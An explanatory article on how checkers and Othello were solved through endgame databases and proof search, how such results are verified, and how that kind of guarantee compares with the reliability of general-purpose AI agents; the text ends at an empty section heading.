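# Whether the search methods that solved games can make general-purpose AI reliable

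## What does it mean to solve a game, and what would make a general AI system reliable?

Solving a game means working out how it ends when neither side makes a mistake. Computers have done this for checkers, which is a draw, and have come very close for one two-player form of poker. These results come with an exact statement of what the program cannot get wrong and evidence that other people can examine. General-purpose AI systems, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants, come with no such statement. They handle a wide range of tasks, often very well, but sometimes fail at easy ones. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the checkers project, has criticised their underlying technology as a basis for reliable AI. "Solved" and "reliable" each have a loose everyday sense and an exact technical one, and whether game-solving methods can help depends on the technical senses.

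### A game small enough to solve by hand

Two players start with five counters and take turns removing one or two. Whoever takes the last counter wins. The game appears as "Taking One or Two" in a classroom worksheet, *Game Theory* (2015). It involves no luck or hidden information, so a patient person can draw every way it might go. The drawing starts at five counters, branches to four and three after the two possible first moves, and continues until no counters are left. This drawing is called the game tree, and it shows all the positions that can arise from the start, joined by the moves that lead from one to the next. The tree for this game contains eight complete games.

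Search means examining possible continuations before choosing a move. Looking forward from five counters soon becomes confusing, so it is easier to start from the end of the game. A player who faces an empty table has lost, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. A player who faces one or two counters can take them all and win. With three counters, any move leaves one or two, which lets the opponent clear the table. A player who faces four or five can therefore win by leaving the opponent with three.

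| Counters left | Counters the player can leave | Result for the player to move | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (game over) | loss | none |
| 1 | 0 | win | take 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | win | take 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | loss | none |
| 4 | 3 or 2 | win | take 1 |
| 5 | 4 or 3 | win | take 2 |

This backward reasoning has a compact general form, which Takizawa (2026), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, states as a recursive definition. Score a finished game +1, 0 or −1 for a win, draw or loss, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. The value of any other position *p* is then

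V(p) = the largest of −V(p·m) over all legal moves m,

where p·m is the position after move m. The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent, whose gain is the mover's loss. With three counters both moves lead to positions worth +1 to the opponent, so V(3) = −1. With five, taking two gives −V(3) = +1, so the first player wins. The value of the starting position is the game value.

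The same rule applies to any finite game in which two players take turns, with no chance and no hidden information. Poker needs different tools because players cannot see each other's cards. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon pointed out that the rule applies to chess, so every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. He added that nobody had a practical method for telling which. Chess is too large a game for the rule to be applied in practice.

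A proof can be much smaller than the tree, however. To prove that the first player wins with five counters, it is enough to find one winning opening move, which is to take two. The proof must then cover both of the opponent's replies, but it needs only one answer to each, so it includes just two of the eight possible games. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) puts the work in the best case at roughly the square root of the whole search space. With ten legal moves at each of twenty turns, that would reduce 10<sup>20</sup> lines of play to something on the order of 10<sup>10</sup>. The saving depends on trying the good moves first, and nobody knows in advance which those are.

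### Three levels of solving

Researchers classify results by how much of the game they cover. The usual definitions come from Allis's *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (1994).

An ultra-weak solution gives the game value and possibly nothing else. The standard example is Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex cannot end in a draw and an extra move never hurts, so the first player must win with perfect play, but this argument does not show which moves win. A weak solution gives the value and a strategy that secures it from the starting position. A strong solution gives the value and a best move for every legal position, including positions that only bad play could produce.

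In the counter game, "the first player wins" is an ultra-weak solution, and "take two, then take whatever the opponent leaves" is a weak one. The table is a strong solution, and it is the only one of the three that covers a pile of four. If the first player blunders by taking one counter, the second player can win, but a weak solution doesn't have to show how. It only has to guarantee the second player the result from the starting position, which is a loss. Takizawa makes the same point about drawn games: a strategy that guarantees a draw is still a valid weak solution even if it misses a win after the opponent's error.

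Two refinements deal with this gap. Schaeffer and Lake describe an "ultra-strong" solution, which also picks, among equally good moves, the one most likely to lead a fallible opponent into a mistake. Takizawa proposes a "semi-strong" solution, which covers every position that can arise when one side plays perfectly and the other plays any legal move. For Connect Four, that solution covered 9,074 times fewer positions than can be reached under the rules. The figure doesn't measure the work needed to find the solution, because the experiment used an existing strong solution to put the best moves first.

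Allis counted a game as weakly or strongly solved only if the strategy could run on reasonable resources, typically a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without this condition, chess would already count as solved, because a short program could in principle search the whole tree, though nobody could use it in practice.

### A champion program and a perfect one

Many people believed that checkers had been solved long before anyone solved it in Allis's sense. In 1962 a program by Arthur Samuel, an early researcher in machine learning, won one game against Robert Nealy, who advertised himself as a master. The press reported that computers had mastered checkers, which Schaeffer and Lake call solving the game "publicly". By their account, Nealy had never risen above the class below master, and he lost through a trivial mistake. In a match a year later he beat the program without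 losing a game. In 1965 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. Samuel did not overestimate the program, but its reputation persisted, and researchers who might have worked on checkers moved to chess.

Chinook, which Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta began in 1989, was a far stronger program. By 1996 it had lost only one of its last 242 games against the best players in the world. Schaeffer and Lake call this solving checkers "practically". Under tournament conditions Chinook searched at least nineteen moves ahead on average, counting each side's moves separately. That rarely reaches the end of a game, so the program needed a heuristic evaluation, an unproven estimate of how good a position is. Chinook's estimate was a weighted sum of 25 features, with different weights for four phases of the game,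 which the team settled on after long discussions with a checkers expert. Once eight or fewer pieces remained, Chinook didn't need an estimate, because an endgame database held the proven value of every such position.

A game from 1990 shows how a program's estimate of a move can differ from what is later proved. Chinook was playing the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and made its tenth move with eighteen pieces still on the board. Tinsley immediately said that it would regret the move, and Chinook resigned on move 36. Some years later, with bigger databases and deeper search, the program proved that the move had lost and that another would have drawn. In each of Chinook's rare defeats, an opponent steered it early into a position where the decisive consequences lay beyond the depth of its search. Another hundred wins would have suggested that such positions were rarer, but would not have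 shown that none were left.

Solving checkers "provably" means establishing the game value and a strategy that always secures it. In 1996 Schaeffer and Lake thought this was within reach, and it took until 2007.

### What general-purpose systems do instead

Today's general-purpose AI systems are built around a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. Its behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical settings rather than hand-written rules. Training adjusts these settings until the network predicts well which piece of text comes next. Developers then train it further by showing it examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. To answer a question, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, the system picks one, and the process repeats. A reasoning model is a language model that has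 learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This takes more test-time compute, meaning computation used on a question after training, and it has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. An agent is such a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, and allowed to act over many steps.

None of this requires working backward from known outcomes. A language model's answer is more like Chinook's evaluation of a position than an entry in its endgame database, because it may be excellent but comes without a proof.

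Engineers who certify aircraft or power stations use a stricter standard of reliability than "usually right". In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions it covers, and documented evidence. The rules of checkers define a loss and determine which positions can occur. For a general assistant, somebody has to write down what counts as failure and which conditions are covered, and it is easy to miss a case. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and the repair goes wrong although no single component seems to have failed.

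### Four properties that go by the name of reliability

Most tests of AI systems measure average performance, the share of tasks a system gets right. This is useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't show which tasks fail or how badly. Whether a high average is enough depends on whether someone checks the system's work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable running on its own.

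Consistency over repeated runs is a separate matter. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by giving an agent the same task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two agents both have an average accuracy of 60%. One solves the same three tasks out of five on every run, so its consistency is 1. The other solves every task on three runs out of five, so its consistency is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second could fail any of them. A high consistency score is not enough on its own, because an agent that always fails also scores 1.

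The team ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets, one of general research-assistant work and one of simulated airline customer service. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness and how well the agents judged their own chances of success, improved only a little. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for general conclusions, and different software around the models might have changed the results. In any setting, though, a system with an independent 90% chance of success on each run has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

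A worst-case guarantee is a bound that holds against every opponent or every input. The player who opens the counter game by taking two has such a guarantee. Trials alone cannot establish one for a system that accepts any text, because they cannot cover every input. Even a perfect score on the tests by Rabanser and colleagues would not provide one, because they deliberately left out adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. Even without such attacks, many of the models they tested remained sensitive to rewordings that kept an instruction's meaning. They also left harm out of their overall score, because an average can hide the fact that a system behaves safely 99% of the time but does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

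The last property is that other people can check the result. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes programs that deliver a certificate with every answer, which is data that lets someone confirm the answer without trusting the program. Its introductory example asks whether the points of a network can be coloured red and blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. An ordinary program answers only yes or no. A certifying program also supplies the colouring if the answer is yes, or, if the answer is no, a closed loop with an odd number of lines, around which red and blue cannot alternate. Checking either certificate takes far less skill than writing the program.

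A bug helped make this a design principle. In 1991 the software library LEDA gained a program for deciding whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. Two years later a researcher sent LEDA's developers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a network the program had rejected, along with a drawing of it without crossings. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify its answers in a form the user can easily check.

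A certificate shows only that one particular answer is correct. The program may still answer the next question wrongly or not at all, although a sound checker will detect any wrong answer. Checkers can also contain errors. A published version of one LEDA checker omitted a necessary test. For games, Takizawa accordingly distinguishes the stored solution, which a program needs to play perfectly, from the proof certificate, which an outsider needs to confirm the solution.

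A certificate also makes it less important how a program reached its answer. Someone who has a valid two-colouring, for example, doesn't need to know how the program found it. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure and an honest refusal to answer as a success, which is sensible when the user has no certificate and only the reasoning to judge the answer by.

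The first question is which of these properties game programs achieved (high average performance, consistency, a worst-case guarantee, results that others can check) and how. The second is whether the same methods still work for general-purpose AI on tasks that have no rules defining the legal moves and who has won.

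## How was checkers solved?

In July 2007 Schaeffer's team announced a proof that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. This is a weak solution in Allis's terms, meaning that the team's program can always get at least a draw from the starting position, with either colour. The proof combines a search backward from the end of the game with a search forward from the start.

The rules of checkers helped make it solvable. Each player starts with twelve pieces, which move only on the 32 dark squares of an 8 × 8 board. An ordinary piece, or checker, moves one square diagonally forward. It becomes a king when it reaches the far side, and can then also move backward. Pieces capture by jumping over an enemy piece, which then leaves the board for good, and a player who can capture must do so. A player with no pieces or no legal move loses, and a repeated position counts as a draw.

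### From the championship to the proof

Chinook became the first program in any game to earn a match for the world title when it finished second to Marion Tinsley in the 1990 US championship. The checkers federations refused to let a machine compete for a human title, so Tinsley resigned as champion, and they created a separate man-machine championship. Tinsley won the 1992 match by four wins to two, with 33 draws. In the 1994 rematch, the first six games were draws, and then Tinsley withdrew because of ill health. He died the following April. Chinook became man-machine champion and defended the title twice against grandmaster Don Lafferty, but no match could now show whether it had overtaken Tinsley. A proof could establish more than a match result, because if checkers was a draw, a program with a perfect strategy would never lose to anyone.

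According to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007), Schaeffer suspended the work in 1997, with the eight-piece databases complete, because computers lacked the power and memory to go further. When he resumed in 2001, the team took one month to recompute the databases that had first taken seven years. It finished the ten-piece databases in 2005 and the proof in 2007.

Checkers has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions. Schaeffer and Lake calculated this by counting the ways to place up to twelve pieces a side on the squares where each kind of piece may stand. The count includes many positions that no game could reach, such as twelve kings against twelve kings, but nobody has found a simple way to exclude them all.

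### Backward from the end

The team filled in a table for the end of the game, much as one does for the counter game. With one piece on the board there are 120 positions, and the side with the piece wins all of them. Any capture in a two-piece position leads to one of these. Since captured pieces never return, a capture at every later stage also leads to a smaller table that is already complete.

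Moves that capture nothing are harder to handle, because kings can move back and forth indefinitely. This problem never arises in the counter game, where the pile always shrinks. In *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues (2004) describe dealing with the problem by dividing the positions into slices, based on the number of pieces and kings on each side and how far each side's most advanced checker had travelled. Checkers cannot retreat, so when the leading checker advances, the game passes into a slice that the program has already finished.

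Within a slice, the program first handled positions with a capture available, which typically made up more than 60% of the total. Captures are compulsory, so the smaller tables settle these positions. Next it looked up the moves of the leading checkers. It then went through the remaining positions repeatedly, labelling wins and losses by the same rule as in the counter game, because each new label could settle more positions on the next pass. When a pass changed nothing, the unlabelled positions were draws, because neither player could force a win. Some slices needed more than 180 passes, and the largest contained 171 billion positions. Checking the results took about 40% of the running time, which was sensible because an outside recalculation had found errors in the older tables.

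The finished endgame databases hold the values of all 39 trillion positions with up to ten pieces in 237 gigabytes, an average of 154 positions per byte. To save space, the team left out positions where either side could capture, since a short search can recover their values, and used compact codes for long runs of identical results. It also saved a great deal of space by recording only whether a position was a win, a loss or a draw, not how many moves a win would take. As a result, a program can look up that a position is won without finding out how to win it. In one ten-piece ending, the win takes 279 moves, counting each side's moves separately.

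The 39 trillion positions in the tables are only about one in 13 million of all checkers positions, but play tends to reach them quickly because compulsory captures clear the board. Once a line of play gets down to ten pieces, the program can use a proven result instead of searching what might be hundreds of further moves.

### Forward from the start

The forward search had to connect the starting position to these tables. It could skip most of the positions in between, as the proof for the counter game needed only two of the eight possible games.

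The team divided this work between a proof-tree manager and a set of solvers. The manager kept the master copy of the unfinished proof and listed the positions whose values would advance it, usually several hundred at a time. An average of about 50 computers worked through these lists in the last year. On each position, a solver first ran Chinook's ordinary search for about 15 seconds, looking 17 to 23 moves ahead. This produced a heuristic score and occasionally a proven win or loss. If this search proved nothing, a second program ran a different kind of search, designed for proofs, for up to 100 seconds. The manager then received an exact value, a bound such as "at least a draw", or just the heuristic score.

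Chinook's ordinary search uses alpha-beta pruning, the standard method in game programs for decades. Suppose Black has found a move that draws and is considering another. If the program finds that White has a winning reply to the second move, it can skip White's other replies, because Black already has a better move. In general, the program keeps two bounds: the result the player to move has already secured (alpha) and the best result the opponent will allow (beta). It drops any line of play whose value must fall outside them. At its best, this method achieves the square-root saving described earlier.

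Alpha-beta normally searches every line to a similar depth. This wastes effort when a very long line leaves the opponent almost no choice, since such a line may be easier to prove than a short one with many branches. Proof-number search, which Victor Allis and colleagues published in 1994, first explores whatever looks easiest to prove. *Game-Tree Search Using Proof Numbers*, a survey by Kishimoto, Winands and colleagues, describes its rules.

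The method answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the player to move at the start can force a win. It gives each position a pair of numbers. The proof number is the smallest number of unexamined positions that would have to turn out to be wins for the answer to be yes. The disproof number is the smallest number that would have to turn out not to be wins for the answer to be no. An unexamined position gets (1, 1), a win gets (0, ∞) and anything else that is settled gets (∞, 0). The other pairs follow from the positions one move later:

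- When it is the first player's turn, one winning move is enough. The proof number is the smallest of the proof numbers below, and the disproof number is the sum of the disproof numbers.
- When it is the opponent's turn, every reply must lose. The proof number is the sum of the proof numbers below, and the disproof number is the smallest of the disproof numbers.

*An Update on Game Tree Research* (Kishimoto and Mueller, 2014) includes a small example tree. The first player can move to A or B. The opponent can answer A with A1 or A2, and B with any of three unexamined moves. A2 has two unexamined continuations.

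| Position | Player to move | Pair at first | Pair after examining A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | first player | (2, 2) | (2, 3) |
| A | opponent | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
| B | opponent | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| A1 | first player | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| A2 | first player | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

The program chooses which position to examine next by starting at the top and taking the smallest proof number at the first player's turns and the smallest disproof number at the opponent's. This leads to A and then to A1. Examining A1 reveals three legal moves, so its pair becomes (1, 3). The pair for A then changes to (2, 2), and the pair for the start to (2, 3). Proving a win still requires at least two results, but ruling one out now requires at least three instead of two.

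The program next examines a position below A2, because A2 now has a smaller disproof number than A1. Suppose that position is a win. A2 is then a proven win, and A becomes (1, 3). If one of the three positions below A1 also turns out to be a win, A and the start both become (0, ∞), and the program has proved the win without examining any position after B.

Basic proof-number search keeps the whole tree in memory. The checkers solvers used a version that needs less memory and stays in one part of the tree as long as that part remains the best choice. For example, if five moves have proof numbers 15, 6, 5, 2 and 8, it searches below the fourth move until that move's proof number exceeds 5, then returns to compare the others.

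Each search answers only yes or no, so proving a draw takes two searches, one to show that the player to move cannot win and one to show that the same player need not lose. If Chinook's score suggested that a player was well ahead, the solver first tried to prove that this player was not losing, which was usually the easier question. Because the team expected checkers to be a draw, the manager often didn't need the second search.

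The team arrived at this combination by experiment. In 1996 Schaeffer and Lake reported that alpha-beta was usually much faster on checkers positions, but that proof-number search was occasionally far faster. Neither method was effective on its own for the full game.

### Estimates that drop out of the proof

Chinook's scores were estimates, but they decided much of the order in which the work was done. *Solving Checkers* (Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues) explains how those estimates were kept out of the result. The manager began with a threshold of 125 points, where one checker is worth 100. It provisionally treated any score above 125 as a win and any score below −125 as a loss, and built a complete proof on that assumption. It then repeatedly raised the threshold by five points and repaired the proof wherever a score no longer qualified, until the threshold exceeded every possible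 score. By then every branch ended in a database value or in a result that followed from the rules of the game, so a bad score could waste computing time but could not change the outcome.

The team tried this first on the White Doctor, a tournament opening in which Black starts so badly placed that human experts recommend giving up a checker. After one month, in December 2003, the team had a provisional proof at 125 points. Replacing the estimates with proofs took far longer, even though experts would have called many of the positions hopeless for one side. The losing side could keep sacrificing pieces to delay reaching the databases, and the program had to follow every such line to its end. In August 2004 the team thought it had finished, then found that the program had wrongly left out some trivial positions in which one side was at least seven checkers ahead. It finished proving those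 in January 2005. The opening is a draw, and Black can secure it by giving up the checker as experts recommend.

Repeated positions posed a subtler problem. To save time, a search program stores the value of each position it has worked out and reuses it when other moves lead to the same position. But in a game where repetition means a draw, a position's value can depend on the moves that led to it. Take a position E in which White can either win at once or make a quiet move to position H, where Black's only legal move leads back to E. A search that goes from E to H and back to E has found a repetition, so it may store H as a draw. If another game reaches H without passing through E, Black must move to E for the first time, and White wins. A program that reuses the stored draw will miss the win, and the mistake may spread all the way up the tree.

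The solvers used the remedy from *A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem* (Kishimoto and Müller, 2004). If a result depends on a repetition, the program stores it with a code for the moves that led to the position. When the same position comes up by another route, the program replays the stored proof along the new route and accepts it only if every step still holds. Results that involve no repetition don't need this test. The manager took a simpler precaution and never saved a value that a repetition might have affected. It also gave the solvers no information about earlier moves, so their results held regardless of how a game had reached the position.

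### Why 19 openings were enough

In championship play, the first three moves are drawn at random because games from the normal starting position ended in draws too often. There are about 300 three-move openings. More than 100 duplicate others by reaching the same position in a different order. Alpha-beta reasoning makes most of the rest irrelevant to the value of the starting position, so the team needed to solve only 19 openings.

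Players number the squares from 1 to 32, so 09-13 is a move from square 9 to square 13. Black moves first and has seven possible opening moves, and the team began with 09-13. If White replies 22-17, Black's only legal move is to capture, and the search proved the resulting position a draw. White can therefore get at least a draw against 09-13. For each of White's other six replies, the team found one answer that gives Black at least a draw. White therefore can't do better than a draw, so the value of 09-13 is a draw.

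Black can therefore force at least a draw. The remaining step was to show that none of Black's other six opening moves wins, which requires finding only one reply to each that gives White at least a draw.

| Black's first move | White's replies covered | Black's next moves covered | Openings solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09-13 | all seven | one for each reply | 7 |
| 09-14 | 23-18 | the forced capture | 1 |
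| 10-14 | 23-18 | the forced capture | 1 |
| 10-15 | 22-18 | the forced capture | 1 |
| 11-15 | 22-18 | the forced capture | 1 |
| 11-16 | 23-19 | the forced capture | 1 |
| 12-16 | 24-19 | all seven | 7 |

Five of the replies force Black to capture, so each leaves one position to solve. White could also force a capture after 12-16 by playing 23-19, but human analysts think that this move loses, and the team's preliminary analysis supported this. The team therefore used 24-19 and dealt with all seven of Black's continuations.

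The team proved that seven of the 19 openings are draws and one is a loss for Black. For the other eleven, it proved only that Black cannot win, so some may also be losses. Whether they are does not change the value of the game. IEEE Spectrum reported that all 19 openings end in draws, which is more than the team proved.

### How 10<sup>14</sup> steps covered 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions

The manager's stored tree contains roughly 10<sup>7</sup> positions, and the solvers searched about 10<sup>7</sup> further positions for each of them. The forward search therefore covered about 10<sup>14</sup> positions, or about a five-millionth of the total. The manager sent out about 15 million positions, but only 3.3 million remained after the team removed everything the proof didn't need.

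Neither half of the method could have solved checkers alone. Storage alone would have required databases covering all 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions. Schaeffer's team estimated that these would take up about 10<sup>18</sup> bytes, or a million terabytes, even with excellent compression.

For search without databases, the team made deliberately optimistic assumptions. A game lasts 70 moves, of which 23 are forced captures that take one piece each. At each of the other 47 turns the player has eight choices. This gives 8<sup>47</sup> lines of play, and perfect alpha-beta pruning would halve the exponent:

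8<sup>47/2</sup> ≈ 10<sup>21</sup>

That is ten million times the work done, and the team estimated it would take longer than a lifetime on 2007 computers. In the combined method, the databases made the search much shallower, and the search avoided most of the positions that a complete database would need to hold.

### What the proof leaves open

The team did not find the best move in every position. The proof gives no value for most positions with more than ten pieces, because its strategy never leads to them. Like any weak solution, it also doesn't necessarily show how to take advantage of a mistake. The databases give the value of every position with ten pieces or fewer, but they don't show how to reach a win, so a program could in principle hold a won position and keep moving without ever winning. Schaeffer and colleagues mentioned this danger but had not seen it happen in practice.

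The team also stored only the upper part of the proof, because writing out every line down to the databases would have taken many tens of terabytes. When a game goes beyond the stored part, the solver works out the continuation again in about two minutes. This is within Allis's limit of several minutes per move, but it makes the solver part of the solution.

Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum that players would love a complete table, which could answer every open question about checkers, but that he had neither the patience nor the technology to produce one.

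### Othello, and the games that remain

Sixteen years later, *Othello Is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) announced a weak solution of Othello, a larger game. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any enemy discs caught in a line between two of their own. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Othello has roughly 10<sup>28</sup> positions, about 20 million times as many as checkers. Like checkers, it ends in a draw with perfect play by both sides.

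Discs never leave the board in Othello, so every game ends within 60 placements and no position can recur after another disc is placed. Takizawa needed neither endgame databases nor a way to handle repeated positions, and used alpha-beta search throughout. He started with all 2,958,551 positions that have 50 empty squares, treating mirror images as the same and leaving out positions with no legal move. He used Edax, a strong Othello program, to estimate the value of each. He then selected 2,587 of these positions whose estimated values, if correct, would make the whole game a draw.

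He then had to prove those values. For each of the 2,587 positions, another program listed positions with 36 empty squares that would together prove its value if the estimates were right. A modified version of Edax searched each of these to the end of the game. Whenever an exact result contradicted its estimate, the program drew up a new list, repeating this until nothing remained to be proved. Edax solved about 1.5 billion of these positions and searched 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> positions in all, about 15,000 times as many as the forward search for checkers.

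As in checkers, the estimates guided the work but were not part of the final proof, and much of the effort went into positions where one side already seemed to be winning easily. Takizawa concluded that a game can't be called solved until those positions are proved too. The resulting player has the same limits as the checkers program. It also needs a lot of computing time in some close positions, and Takizawa described the result as only just meeting the standard for a weak solution.

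Chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go on the full-sized board remain unsolved in 2026, although programs play all three better than any human. A large game is hard to solve when good moves are also difficult to tell from bad ones, as they are in chess. Schaeffer and Lake mention a made-up variant of Go that has about 10<sup>170</sup> positions but is trivial to solve. The first player to place 181 stones on the 361 points wins, so whoever starts will get there first.

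Schaeffer's team put the number of chess positions between 10<sup>40</sup> and 10<sup>50</sup>. The searches for checkers and Othello each examined several thousand times the square root of the game's number of positions, or somewhat more. If chess followed the same pattern, a proof would require searching at least 10<sup>23</sup> positions, tens of thousands of times the work for Othello. Two games are too few to establish a rule, but the estimate fits what both solvers expected. Takizawa suggested that chess might be the next major game to be solved, but warned that this might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. Schaeffer thought in 2007 that even an attempt would have to wait for something like quantum computing, but he did not rule out a solution.

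## How do we know the checkers result is correct?

No one could read the 10<sup>14</sup> positions behind the claim that checkers is a draw. The proof is correct only if the endgame databases hold correct values, the solvers searched without mistakes, and the proof tree covers every reply that matters. Schaeffer's team checked its work as it went and found errors, and an outside comparison found others that the team's tests had missed.

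### How a wrong table can pass every test

In October 2001 two other checkers programmers, Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice, calculated the values of all positions with up to eight pieces. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared these values with Chinook's, they found a discrepancy in the seven-piece positions. Chinook's databases were wrong for a few thousand positions, although they had passed all the team's tests.

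Those tests compare each position's value with the values one move later, using the same rule as in the counter game. When pieces can move back and forth, false values can satisfy that rule. Suppose White's only move in position A leads to B, and Black's only move in B leads back to A. The game repeats, so both positions are draws. Now suppose a memory fault marks B as a loss for Black. On its next pass, the program marks A as a win for White, because A leads to B. Both false values then pass a later test, because A leads to a position marked as a loss for Black and B leads only to one marked as a win for White.

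This is one way to get a consistent but false table. In its account, the team gives no cause for its error. If the table also stored the number of moves to each win, a test could catch the mistake in A and B, because each would have to be one move further from the win than the other. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a separate program that tested distances as well as values for a family of older board games. Chinook's databases don't include distances, so nobody can test them this way.

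Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the best test is for someone else to compute the same tables and compare the results. But the second program has to be separate from the first. In *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, a survey of errors in game databases, Hurd and Haworth note that the program used to verify one widely used set of chess tables shared 80% of its code with the program that built them. They also write that the comparison with Dodgen and Trice revealed errors on both sides, whereas the checkers team mentions only Chinook's.

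For the larger tables, the team twice offered to exchange results with someone else who was computing the nine-piece positions, but that person declined. Before the ten-piece tables were complete, the team wrote, "Are the databases correct? We do not know." Ed Gilbert later told the checkers website The Checker Maven that he had built his own ten-piece database on a group of computers that ran for a year. When Schaeffer announced the proof in 2007, the journalist Kenneth Chang reported that a checkers hobbyist had verified major components of it with another program.

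### Faults in the machines and the code

While building the databases, the team had to deal with a faulty processor, bad memory, a disk crash, network errors and its own operating mistakes. A faulty memory chip was much harder to notice than a dead disk. To catch copying errors, the team computed a short check number from each file before and after sending it over the network. The two numbers differed at least once a month. The team also stored a check number with every 1,024 bytes of the databases, which exposed a subtle bug in the program and some failed disk reads that the operating system had not reported. Even so, part of a database occasionally failed its final test when the logs showed no fault.

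Hurd and Haworth add compiler errors to this list, but the team describes a problem that programmers can easily miss and that isn't necessarily a fault in the compiler. A 32-bit number can label about four billion positions, but the largest tables had more than 100 billion, so the program needed 64-bit numbers. Most compilers for C, the language the team used, convert between the two sizes automatically and may cut off part of a number without a warning.

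People who checked lines of the finished proof against published human analysis found mistakes only in the human analysis. This is weak evidence that the proof is correct, because errors in human analysis can go unnoticed for a long time. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* recounts a dispute over a position that a checkers journal had called a win for White in 1800. A proof in a paper persuaded other players in 1900. In 1997, Chinook found within a split second that the position was a draw, and the accepted proof had an error on its third move.

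### Would one error change the result?

The team argued in 2007 that any remaining error would probably not matter. It wrote that a wrong value for a position 40 moves from the start had a "vanishingly small" chance of changing the value of the whole game.

A simple model shows when this is true. Suppose the proof credits Black with at least a draw in a position that Black actually loses. White needs only one winning line, so the error always passes up through White's turns. At Black's turns, it stops if Black has another move that holds the draw. About 20 of the 40 moves are Black's. If the chance that Black has no other such move is 1/2 at each turn, the error reaches the start with probability (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million. If the chance is 9/10, the probability is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. Forced moves are common in checkers because captures are compulsory. In three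 of the 19 openings, the stored proof never goes as deep as 40 moves, although the solvers searched further.

The argument also applies only to the game value. If the stored strategy contains a bad move where Black also has a good one, checkers is still a draw, but a program that follows the strategy can lose. A weak solution includes a strategy as well as a value, so an error that leaves the value unchanged can still make the solution wrong.

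An experiment on another game supports the claim about isolated errors. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) solved Go on small boards under a rule that forbids recreating any earlier board position. As with repetition in checkers, a stored result may hold after one sequence of moves and fail after another. Kharma and Schintke deliberately made their solver accept bad results while it repeatedly solved benchmark positions. In 62,260 cases the solver reused a stored result without establishing that it applied, and the final answer never changed. In another 28,623 cases they reversed the winner of a stored result, which changed the answer once. They estimate with 95% confidence that the chance of a reversed winner changing an answer is at most about 1 in 6,000.

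A bug is more dangerous than a random fault because it can affect all the alternatives. A program that misjudges one kind of position may also misjudge the positions after Black's second and third moves, so the 20 chances to stop the error are no longer independent. Hurd and Haworth describe a program for building chess tables that failed to record some positions where a player was already checkmated. The errors spread to seven four-piece tables, 35 five-piece tables and many six-piece tables before a user noticed. The checkers team's argument doesn't cover such errors. Running a program again can expose a random fault but will usually reproduce a bug, so the second run needs different code.

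A search can be free of errors but solve the game under slightly different rules. An earlier solver had found that Black wins all 28 points on a 4 × 7 Go board, but Kharma and Schintke found that Black wins by only 12. Neither search was wrong, because the earlier one had used a different rule for repeated positions. That solver's code was never public, so Kharma and Schintke had to solve the board from scratch to discover this.

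### What outsiders can recheck

The checkers team put its proof online, but only the upper part is stored. Going further requires running a solver again, which takes about two minutes per position. The finished proof has 3.3 million positions, so repeating the searches would have taken one computer of the time up to twelve years, or 50 computers about three months. This would catch random faults in the original searches, but it would not catch a bug in the solver unless the person repeating them wrote a new solver. Even then, the check would depend on the endgame databases.

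Takizawa published more of the material behind the Othello result: the modified version of Edax, the analysis programs and the raw outputs. He ran most of the work on computers with error-correcting memory and argued, as the checkers team had, that a stray error would be very unlikely to overturn the draw. Anyone can check any of his 1.5 billion solved positions by solving it again. But if 3,000 randomly chosen positions were all correct, the error rate would probably be below one in a thousand, which could still mean up to 1.5 million wrong values.

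In November 2023, Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* (2023) noted that nobody had yet verified the result independently. The closest thing to an outside check came that month in *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), a thread on a chess-programming forum. One participant worried that Takizawa's changes to Edax might let it skip moves that a proof must cover. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, read the altered code and approved it. He explained that the changes affected the speed of the search but not its result, and ran both versions on 37 test positions. He did not repeat the full computation, and nobody appears to have done so since.

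### Proving that a table follows from the rules

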